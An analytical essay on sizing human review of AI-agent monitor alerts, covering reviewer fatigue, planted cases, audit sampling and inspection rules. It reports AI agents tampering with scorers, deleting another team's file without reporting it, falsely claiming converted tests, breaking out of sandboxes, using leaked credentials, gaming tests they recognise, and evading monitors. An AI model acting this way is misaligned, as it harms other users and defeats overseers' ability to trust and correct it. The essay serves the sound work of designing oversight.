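Reviewers must not be able to tell which sessions are planted, or start assuming that every obvious failure is planted. At a base rate of 0.001%, planted failures would outnumber real ones in the queue by more than 50 to one. Evans and colleagues told a radiologist that a case was artificial only when the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report. An AI company could likewise tell a reviewer that a session was planted as soon as the reviewer escalates it, before anyone pauses a model or calls a customer.

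### Second readers, rotation and separate auditors

Having two or more people read each alert is another way to reduce misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection beyond what a second reader achieved. But Becker and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether a second reader reduces the low-prevalence effect, and rarity can bias all readers in the same direction.

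In an extreme example from *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students looked for cancerous cells that made up 10% of a set of images, and individuals missed 51% of them. Taking the majority vote of seven students increased the misses, because voting amplifies an error that most voters make.

Epping and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 290 people on a commercial labelling platform labelled cells, 20% of them cancerous. Giving people feedback on a separate set of images, half of them cancerous, reduced misses but increased false alarms. The researchers avoided most of that trade-off by asking people for the probability that each cell was cancerous and correcting these estimates using images with known answers. Averages of nine corrected estimates missed about 9% of the cancerous cells with a false-alarm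 rate of about 3%, while majority votes on yes-or-no answers missed 28%. Few companies could afford nine readers for every alert, but a company could ask each reviewer for a probability and correct it using the planted sessions.

Rotating reviewers between tasks should help with declining attention, but it won't remove the low-prevalence effect, because nearly every alert a rested reviewer sees is still false. Rotation might help more if reviewers worked through a batch of confirmed failures before starting on the live queue, similar to the short spells of frequent targets in the experiments. These batches may have to be frequent, since the caution that Dissanayake and colleagues saw after a visible failure seemed to disappear within one task.

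The case for having separate people audit sessions and answer alerts rests more on reasoning than on experiments. Someone who has closed 500 false alarms under time pressure has learned to expect another, and may do the same during an audit. Separate auditors can work more slowly, and they can reread a sample of closed alerts without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. But failures are even rarer in the unflagged sessions they check. In the running example at a base rate of 0.01%, only about one unflagged session in 100,000 contains a failure, so an auditor could work for years without seeing one. Auditors therefore need planted cases even more than alert reviewers do. When an audit finds no failures, the share of planted cases the auditors missed shows how far to raise the audit's upper limit on the failure rate.

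## Are failure rates really falling?

Alerts lose value only if models really fail less often. On the same test, newer models usually fail less often than their predecessors, sometimes only a tenth as often. But a company has to set its alert thresholds for ordinary use, where there is much less evidence. Some of the measured improvement may also come from models behaving better when they recognise a test, or from monitors missing more failures.

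### Successive models on the same test

The broadest comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of tests that the AI safety company launched on 1 December 2026. One of them measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives several of these results:

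| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, each model would get 125 runs, and every average would be a multiple of 0.8%. Several averages are not, so some scenarios must have more than one variant, and there must be more than 125 runs per model. The estimates are still imprecise. The interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. At that precision, Astra's 0.8% is equivalent to about one cheating run in 140, and its true rate could be as high as about 4%.

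Even so, Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as its predecessor, Opus 5. If the two estimates are about equally precise, that gap is too large to be due to chance. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Flash models are Google's smaller, faster ones, so size may explain part of the difference.

Anthropic found a larger fall when it tested whether models stay inside a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them away from other systems. In a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports the improvement.

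Other comparisons show little or no progress. In July 2026 AISI published cheating rates for five models on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) lists the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Each figure could be off by two or three percentage points, so the three OpenAI models show no clear fall. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5, though better than Mythos 5.

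### Why the results do not form one trend

AISI's 7.8% to 14.1% in July and Astra's 0.8% in December come from different tests, so they don't show a tenfold fall in five months. AISI had models look for a hidden piece of data in a cybersecurity exercise, and counted any shortcut that was outside the task's scope or explicitly banned. Gray Swan used ordinary work tasks and its own definition of cheating. Some tasks offer more chances to break a rule than others, and a model has more reason to break one if it can't find a legitimate solution.

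Rates for a single model vary widely between tests. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so they share a column here:

| Test | Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weakened sandbox | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Gray Swan's cheating test | 4.1% | 4.1% |
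| peralice's benchmark | about 10% | about 30% |

Opus 5.5's rate varies ninefold across the three tests. Older models can have even higher rates on a test that gives them a strong incentive to cheat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode test.

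The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the task. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra had to show its own ability at chess. In all 20 attempts, Astra used a chess program without saying so. Hoang then added a file defining "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, and Astra used the program in none of five attempts. Five attempts are too few to show that the problem has gone, but the difference is too large to be chance. Some of the apparent cheating in the original test may have been a different reading of an ambiguous phrase.

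The choice of which sessions to count can change a rate even more. Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left it open. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 runs in which a model might have reached the internet and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one in 23,500. A later search of 481 million transcripts of many kinds found the same six runs and one more, a rate of about one in 69 million.

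Anthropic also built a test that recreated elements of the incidents. In this test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In a separate AISI exercise that deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). All these rates can be correct because the failure is common in a situation that is very rare. If customers start using a model in that situation more often, failures could rise even while every test score improves.

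Failures may also rise if companies run more agents in teams. Vaid found that 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, though similar agents rarely cheated when working alone. The cheating carried over to a new problem, on which 70% of these agents cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no teammate's work. A low failure rate among agents working alone is therefore weak evidence that they will rarely fail in teams.

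Counting user reports doesn't show whether failure rates are falling. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reported incidents, 121 of them rated severe. Nobody knows how many sessions those users ran, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the collection. If use quadrupled while the failure rate halved, the number of reports would double.

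### Failure rates in real coding sessions

Transluce's study of 8,600 real coding sessions comes closest to measuring the conditions a deployed monitor would face. Zhang counted a case as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product. In one case of overselling, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then said it had converted the tests.

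In the public dataset, 1.9% of 4,990 sessions contained severe monitor evasion, Zhang's term for weakening checks without permission, and 1.8% of 4,788 contained severe overselling. In Transluce's own traffic, the rates were 0.0% of 3,671 sessions for monitor evasion, which after rounding means at most one case, and 0.1% of 3,627 for overselling, or two to five cases.

Suppose the example monitor, with its sensitivity of 90% and false-alarm rate of 1%, watches a million sessions a week at each of these rates, and each alert costs $20 to review:

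| Sessions and behaviour | Base rate | Failures flagged | False alarms | Precision | Review cost per failure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, monitor evasion | 1.9% | 17,100 | 9,810 | 64% | $31 |
| Transluce, overselling | 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | $242 |
| Transluce, monitor evasion, if there was one case | 0.027% | 245 | 9,997 | 2.4% | $835 |

If catching a failure saves $100 of an engineer's time, reading the alerts is worth the cost in the public sessions but not in Transluce's. If it saves $5,000, reading them is worth the cost in both.

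The two datasets differ too much for an average to describe either one. Across both, about 1.1% of sessions contained severe monitor evasion, which implies a precision of 50%. A company that used one figure for all its customers would hire too many reviewers for some and too few for others. It should randomly audit its own traffic to estimate the base rate for each kind of work before it sets a threshold.

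The study can't show whether failures are becoming rarer, because each model handled a different, non-random set of sessions. Zhang warns against comparing the models for the same reason.

Anthropic reports that during its internal use of Mythos 5.1, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched other agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses). If a session contains 50 completions and failures are isolated, up to 0.5% of sessions could contain a failure. The count includes only failures that Anthropic's monitoring caught.

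### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it detects a test, which would make the measured failure rate too low. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

In November 2026 peralice tested two models on a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line to the start of the instructions, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

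The fall from 57% to 34% between the two models might come from evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator examined the model's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and this shaped a choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

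Suppose Fable 5.2 recognised peralice's task as a test in 43% of the runs without the extra line, and cheated in 7% of the runs where it did. For its overall cheating rate to be 34%, it would have to cheat in 54% of the remaining runs, nearly as often as Fable 5.1. Almost all the improvement would then come from recognising the test. The 43% comes from different tasks, so this calculation shows only that the explanation is possible.

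The improvement may also be limited to obvious traps. When peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, the model exploited the flaw. It also seemed to lie and overclaim about as often as Opus 5.5.

AISI's December 2026 report on monitoring found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this and still act as it would in ordinary use. But if it did behave differently, the test would reveal very little, because the model was unsuspecting in so few runs. For example, if a model never failed in the 96% of runs where it suspected a test, a measured failure rate of 3.1% would mean that it failed in about 78% of the other runs.

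Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. When Anthropic simulated the conditions of Mythos 5's incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. A model that thinks nobody can get hurt may do things in a test that it would refuse to do to a real company, so some tests may overstate the failure rate. cheema complains that Anthropic has published almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

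### When the monitor misses more

Monitoring real use avoids relying on artificial tests, but a drop in real alerts may mean only that the monitor is missing more. The Mythos 5 incident shows how far a monitor's sensitivity can fall. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to reach a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

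Anthropic later tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning and actions after a session. They would have missed this incident because they accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* cites Anthropic's finding that the monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. Both percentages describe this one incident, not the 141,000 runs in Anthropic's first search, so they don't measure the monitor's general sensitivity.

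With the reasoning included, the monitor flagged an attack on real companies about 1% of the time, which is how often the example monitor flags harmless sessions. If it also flagged 1% of harmless actions, its likelihood ratio would be about 1, and an alert would give almost no evidence of an attack.

Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. METR's monitors caught less sandbagging without it, and the 50% figure doesn't measure how many harmless actions the monitor would then flag. A company could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and have people read the sessions where the results differ most.

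Other safeguards did better on the same record. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. The cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5 would have stopped the three main incidents, but they were off during the exercises, as is standard in tests of this type. Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and staff found the fourth incident only after they came across that set while gathering records for METR.

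Training can make a monitor less sensitive too. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) explains that when developers penalise the cheating a monitor detects, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. If the company then uses the same monitor to measure the finished model, the measured failure rate can fall without any real improvement. The company should measure the model with at least one monitor that it kept out of training.

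Newer models may also be better at avoiding detection. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing side tasks unnoticed. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Tests built from real usage

The best way to compare two models is to give both the same tasks, taken from real work. OpenAI did something close to this in a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

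Flags and failures can fall by different amounts. Suppose Sol drew 100 flags and Astra 50, and 30 in each set were false alarms. The real failures among them would have fallen from 70 to 20, a drop of 71%. But if Astra's failures were harder to detect, the flags would overstate the improvement. To measure the actual change, people would have to read a sample of flagged and unflagged sessions from both models without knowing which model produced each one.

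Tests can detect some kinds of failure automatically. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds detectable ways to cheat to an existing set of coding and command-line tasks, so a program can identify cheating without a human or AI judge. A company could add similar opportunities to tasks from its own traffic, then measure how often each model took them and what share of these cases its monitor caught. This would cover only the kinds of cheating the company had created opportunities for, and the models might recognise the traps.

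A model can still recognize that a simulation built from real tasks is a test. AIAIAI.FYI notes that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal this, and OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its results for GPT-6 Astra show. A company can measure the problem by auditing a random sample of one model's live sessions, then giving the same model the same tasks in simulation. If the model fails much less often in the simulation, the test probably underestimates failures in real use.

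These comparisons also require many tasks. If two models each attempt 54,000 tasks and the failure rate halves from 0.1% to 0.05%, the expected number of failures falls from 54 to 27, a difference that chance would seldom produce. If the rate halves from 0.01% to 0.005%, the expected number falls from about five to about three, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Each model would have to attempt about 470,000 tasks for there to be an 80% chance of detecting that second improvement.

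## Should checks be relaxed as a clean record grows?

A company whose audits have found almost nothing for months will want to do fewer of them. Reviewers are expensive, and they miss more failures when nearly everything they read is harmless. Factories have the same problem with production-line inspectors, and since the 1940s they have used written rules for when to inspect less and when to go back to inspecting more.

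### Inspecting less after a run of good items

Harold Dodge of Bell Laboratories published the first of these rules in 1943, for products that come off a line one at a time. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes the steps. The inspector checks every item until a set number in a row, called the clearing number, have no defects, and then checks only a random fraction of the items. As soon as one of these has a defect, the inspector goes back to checking every item until another run of the same length has no defects.

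If every item is equally likely to have a defect, and defects are independent, the long-run share of items inspected is

share inspected = fraction ÷ (fraction + (1 − fraction) × (1 − defect rate)^clearing number)

Suppose the clearing number is 300, the fraction is 5%, and the inspector replaces every defective item found with a good one.

| Defect rate on the line | Share of items inspected | Share of output still defective |
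|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99.8% | 0.006% |
| 1% | 52% | 0.48% |
| 0.1% | 6.6% | 0.093% |
| 0.01% | 5.1% | 0.0095% |

Inspection adjusts to the defect rate because a bad process hardly ever produces 300 good items in a row. With these settings, on average no more than about 0.5% of the items leaving the factory are defective, however many defects the line produces. *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* (Mikami, 1956) describes the plan's purpose as holding defects in accepted goods to a chosen low figure.

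The plan catches a much smaller share of defects when they are rare. At a defect rate of 0.1%, about 93% of them get through, and output is good only because the process was already good. Sampling at such a low defect rate is mainly a way to notice when the process gets worse.

The 0.5% limit also depends on statistical control, which *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, by Derman, Johns and Lieberman, defines as every item having the same chance of being defective, independently of the others. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without statistical control, but that limit can be much higher. For example, a process might make only defective items once sampling begins and only good ones once full inspection returns. On average, 19 defective items would pass before one fell into the 5% sample, and 300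 good ones would follow, so about 6% of the output would be defective. No ordinary machine behaves like this, but an AI agent might if it could tell when its overseers had relaxed their checks.

ISO 2859-1, an international standard for goods that arrive in batches, has three levels of inspection: normal, tightened and reduced. The inspector takes a sample from each batch and rejects the batch if the sample contains too many defects. Under the 1999 edition, inspection starts at the normal level and moves to tightened if two of five or fewer consecutive batches fail. It returns to normal after five batches in a row pass. If five batches fail while inspection is tightened, the buyer stops accepting goods until the supplier has fixed the problem.

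Qualifying for reduced inspection takes longer. Each good batch adds two or three points to a score, depending on the sampling plan, and a bad one resets it to zero. Inspection can be reduced once the score reaches 30, which takes 10 to 15 good batches in a row, but only if production is steady and the responsible authority agrees. A sample of 80 items then typically shrinks to 32. Normal inspection resumes after a single failed batch or an interruption in production.

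SQC Online's *Switching Between Screening and Sampling According to CSP-1* notes that Dodge's plan also works for batches, so an AI company could treat each day's sessions as a batch. Such rules are attractive because the company commits to them in advance. Without them, managers tend to cut checks gradually when nothing goes wrong, and nobody has decided what would make the company restore them.

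### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing a staged relaxation of checks on an AI system that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The company Nolla Health began the one-year pilot in October 2026, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before it goes out. For up to about 500 more patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews each one afterwards. After that, a physician reviews only a sample.

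Accounts of the sample differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly reviews. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company as saying a physician will review 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To reach the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also requires all parties to sign any change to the safety protocol, so the company can't loosen the checks further on its own.

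If physicians found no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 3%. A further 500 without errors would by themselves put it below about 0.6%. These limits alone are not very reassuring, since an error rate of 0.6% would affect 60 of every 10,000 patients. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, which is a stronger protection because even a wrong choice is unlikely to do serious harm.

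The record probably won't be clean, either. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases, which would mean up to four disagreements in the first 100. A disagreement isn't always an error, and the 95% target allows for some. The target is a reasonable test for large shortfalls. If the true agreement rate were only 90%, the system would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. Requiring no serious adverse events is a much weaker test, because 100 patients are too few to detect a harm that affects one in 1,000.

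An earlier Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, shows that a system can stay in the first stage for months. Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. After five months, doctors were still checking its work and had agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent review.

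What the record covers also matters. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says physicians will check the first 250 patients in real time, while Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says they will check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. If all 250 renewals in a class were clean, its error rate would be below about 1.2%. If the 250 were instead spread across all 192 drugs, there would be only one or two clean renewals per drug, which is almost no evidence about any of them.

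### How quickly a sample notices a change

Once Nolla's physicians review only a sample, they need to notice if the system gets worse. Suppose its error rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, perhaps after a software update. The table shows how long physicians would take to find the errors using weekly samples of different sizes, assuming they recognise every error they see.

| Prescriptions reviewed each week | Average wait for the first error | Wait for a 95% chance of one error | Wait for a 95% chance of two |
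|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 weeks | 30 weeks | 48 weeks |
| 50 | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 100 | 1 week | 3 weeks | 5 weeks |

The last column matters because one error is ambiguous. Even at the old rate of 0.1%, physicians would have a 26% chance of finding at least one error in 299 reviews, the number needed for the middle column. But the company says the first two stages will last at least 12 weeks, which leaves at most 40 weeks of the pilot. At ten reviews a week, the pilot could end before physicians find a second error.

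If reviewers always check 10% of prescriptions, the number of patients affected before they find an error doesn't depend on how many patients sign up, though the wait in weeks does. At a 1% error rate, a 95% chance of finding at least one error takes 299 reviews, or about 3,000 prescriptions, of which about 30 would be wrong. That may be acceptable for acne creams. Patients also check in weekly and can message a physician, so errors with visible effects should be found sooner. Reviewers can't count on similar reports when an AI agent quietly weakens a security check.

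### What testing cannot establish

Software engineers argued decades ago that a clean record can't be long enough for the most serious risks. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical airliner systems cause fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

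Finding and fixing faults is also a slow way to reach such rates. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, testers could expect the next failure in about 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, they could expect it in about 1,054. Testing time had grown almost 12-fold, but the expected time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. Engineers find and fix the most frequent faults first, and the rest take longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

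A repair can also introduce a new fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to be confident that it has not is to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure from the repair. The same doubt applies to everything a new version of an AI model does. Suppose a company audits 3,000 sessions a week and wants to show a failure rate below 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 clean sessions, or ten weeks. If it releases a new model every eight weeks, it replaces each model before the audit is complete. The old model's record is still some evidence, since the two models usually have much in common, but nobody knows how much of it applies to the new one.

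The record can become outdated even if the model stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. In Transluce's study of coding agents, severe overselling was about 18 times as common in the public sessions as in Transluce's own. A clean record with one group of customers is therefore weak grounds for relaxing checks when the model serves another group.

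Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that their earlier basic message still held. They deny having set any fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests practical, but the main doubt was now about the test set-up and the program that judges the results. An AI company that has one model grade millions of simulated sessions from another has the same problem. More sessions reduce the statistical uncertainty but don't reveal failures that the grader can't recognise.

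Very rare failures can also be harmful enough to justify keeping checks in place after a long clean run. Suppose one session in a million contains a failure that would cost $10 million and that a review could prevent. With a million sessions a week, this happens about once a week. A random audit of 30,000 sessions would find no such failures 97% of the time. If the company took that as a reason to stop reading the example monitor's alerts, it would save about $200,000 a week on reviews but give up as much as $9 million a week in prevented losses.

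A clean record can justify relaxing checks when mistakes would do little harm. If the worst likely outcome is a rash, an error rate below 0.6% may be good enough, and 500 clean cases can be enough evidence of that. The same 500 cases don't justify giving a model unsupervised access to customers' bank accounts, where errors can do much more harm.

### Counting the sessions between failures

Weekly counts are a poor way to notice change when failures are rare. If reviewers audit 50 sessions a week and 0.1% contain a failure, they will find about one every 20 weeks. Nearly every weekly count will already be zero, so the counts can't show an improvement.

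Quality engineers chart the gaps between defects, measured in items checked, and hospitals use similar charts for rare infections. If failures are independent, the formula for the size of a random audit also gives the chance of a gap of any length. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the average gap is 1,000 sessions, and there is a 5% chance that a gap will be 51 sessions or shorter. If the rate has risen to 1%, that chance is 40%. A single short gap is therefore worth investigating, but a company that waited for one would often miss the change at first.

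Adding several gaps together works much better. After any failure, the chance of at least three more within the next 818 audited sessions is 5% if the failure rate is 0.1% and 99% if it is 1%. At the higher rate, the third would arrive after 300 sessions on average, which takes six weeks at 50 audits a week or less than two working days at 1,000 a week. The chart can also show improvement, because a gap of more than 3,000 sessions would have only a 5% chance of occurring if the rate were still 0.1%.

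These calculations are unreliable if failures come in clusters. When one agent's cheating spreads to its teammates, a run of very short gaps between failures may come from a single incident. Reviewers should investigate the run immediately but count it as one event on the chart.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act lets companies set these numbers. Its strictest duties on oversight apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, and override or stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

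Providers must keep collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after it is sold. They must also report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The deadline is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty since August 2025 to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay.

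The Act sets no alert threshold, minimum precision or sampling rate. It requires oversight to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. Its closest rule to a numerical standard requires two people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Companies must also keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, which gives auditors something to sample, but a provider could audit 1% of sessions or 0.001% and argue in either case that this was proportionate. Utah's protocol is more specific, so a regulator can more easily tell whether a company has followed it.

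### One plan for a million sessions a week

Suppose a company runs a million sessions a week, and 0.01% of them contain a failure. In 50,000 of the million, the model can move money, reach customer data or change live systems. Catching a failure prevents an average loss of $100,000 in these sensitive sessions and $2,000 in the rest. Reviewing a session costs $20 and takes 15 minutes, and reviewers recognise 80% of the failures in the sessions they review.

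An alert is worth reading if the chance of a failure is above 0.025% in a sensitive session or 1.25% in an ordinary one, allowing for the failures that reviewers overlook. The company therefore sets a lower threshold for sensitive sessions than for ordinary ones. The error rates are invented, but a real monitor would have a similar trade-off.

| Group | Sessions | Failures | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Alerts | Precision |
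|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 50,000 | 5 | 94% | 2% | 1,005 | 0.5% |
| Ordinary | 950,000 | 95 | 60% | 0.05% | 532 | 11% |

Suppose the company could instead catch 90% of failures in ordinary sessions with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That would produce about 9,050 more alerts and catch 28 or 29 more failures. Only 0.3% of the extra alerts would be real, well below the 1.25% needed to justify reading them.

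People also read random samples of the sessions that raised no alert, about 1% of the sensitive ones and 0.1% of the ordinary ones. Planted failures make up 5% of what they read.

| Weekly work | Sessions read |
|---|---|
| Alerts from sensitive sessions | 1,005 |
| Alerts from ordinary sessions | 532 |
| Random audits of unflagged sensitive sessions | 500 |
| Random audits of unflagged ordinary sessions | 1,000 |
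| Planted failures, half among alerts and half among audits | 160 |
| Total | 3,197 |

This takes 20 full-time reviewers and costs about $64,000 a week. The reviewers find about 49 of the week's 100 failures, nearly all through alerts, and prevent about $467,000 in losses. They still miss about one failure a week in the sensitive sessions, so the company should also limit what the model can do there without permission.

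The random audits find very little. In unflagged ordinary sessions, about one in 25,000 contains a failure, so even perfect auditors would find one only about every six months. Their job is to set off the alarm if that changes. The company writes down the triggers beforehand:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Two failures in random audits of ordinary sessions, no more than 2,500 audited sessions apart | Double the ordinary audits and lower the ordinary alert threshold until someone finds the cause |
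| Any failure in a random audit of a sensitive session | Read connected sessions and require a person's approval for that kind of action |
| Reviewers miss more than a quarter of the planted failures among alerts over four weeks | Retrain them and cut the number of low-scoring alerts they read |
| A new model version, or access to a new kind of tool | Return to the starting audit rates and begin a new record |

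The first trigger would go off by chance only about once in five years. If missed failures in ordinary sessions suddenly rose 25-fold, from 38 a week to about 950, the trigger would go off after about two weeks on average. After a tenfold rise, it would take six or seven weeks. Rises that large would mean the model had started to fail far more often. The plan assumes 95 failures a week, so a monitor that caught nothing would raise the number missed only 2.5-fold, and the trigger would take about a year to go off. The company should therefore also run the monitor every week on sessions known to contain failures, which would reveal a complete breakdown of the monitor within days.

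The second trigger replaces Dodge's return to full inspection. Reading every sensitive session would require more than 300 reviewers, so the company restricts the model instead, much as a buyer under the ISO rules stops accepting batches. Doubling the ordinary audits requires about six more reviewers, whom the company needs to train in advance.

The company can cut ordinary audits from 1,000 to 500 a week after 13 weeks in which they find no failures, if reviewers have also done well on the planted cases. If the monitor misses 38 failures a week, as assumed, the chance that 13 weeks of audits find no failures is about 60%. That chance drops below 1% if the model starts failing so often that the monitor misses ten times as many. But it is still about 27% if the monitor stops catching anything, so the company should also confirm that the monitor still flags known failures. Halving the audits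 saves $10,000 a week but doubles the time needed to notice a problem, so the company should not keep halving them.

Audits of sensitive sessions stay at 500 however clean the record is. After 13 weeks without a failure, the upper bound from the rule of three would still be about 22 missed failures a week in those sessions, which could cause losses of more than $2 million.

The company can first try a new model version on a tenth of its traffic. It gives the new version the full 1,000 ordinary audits a week and the old version, which has a long record, 500. Because the new version gets as many audits as it would with all the traffic, the company would detect a much worse version about as quickly, after a tenth as many failures.
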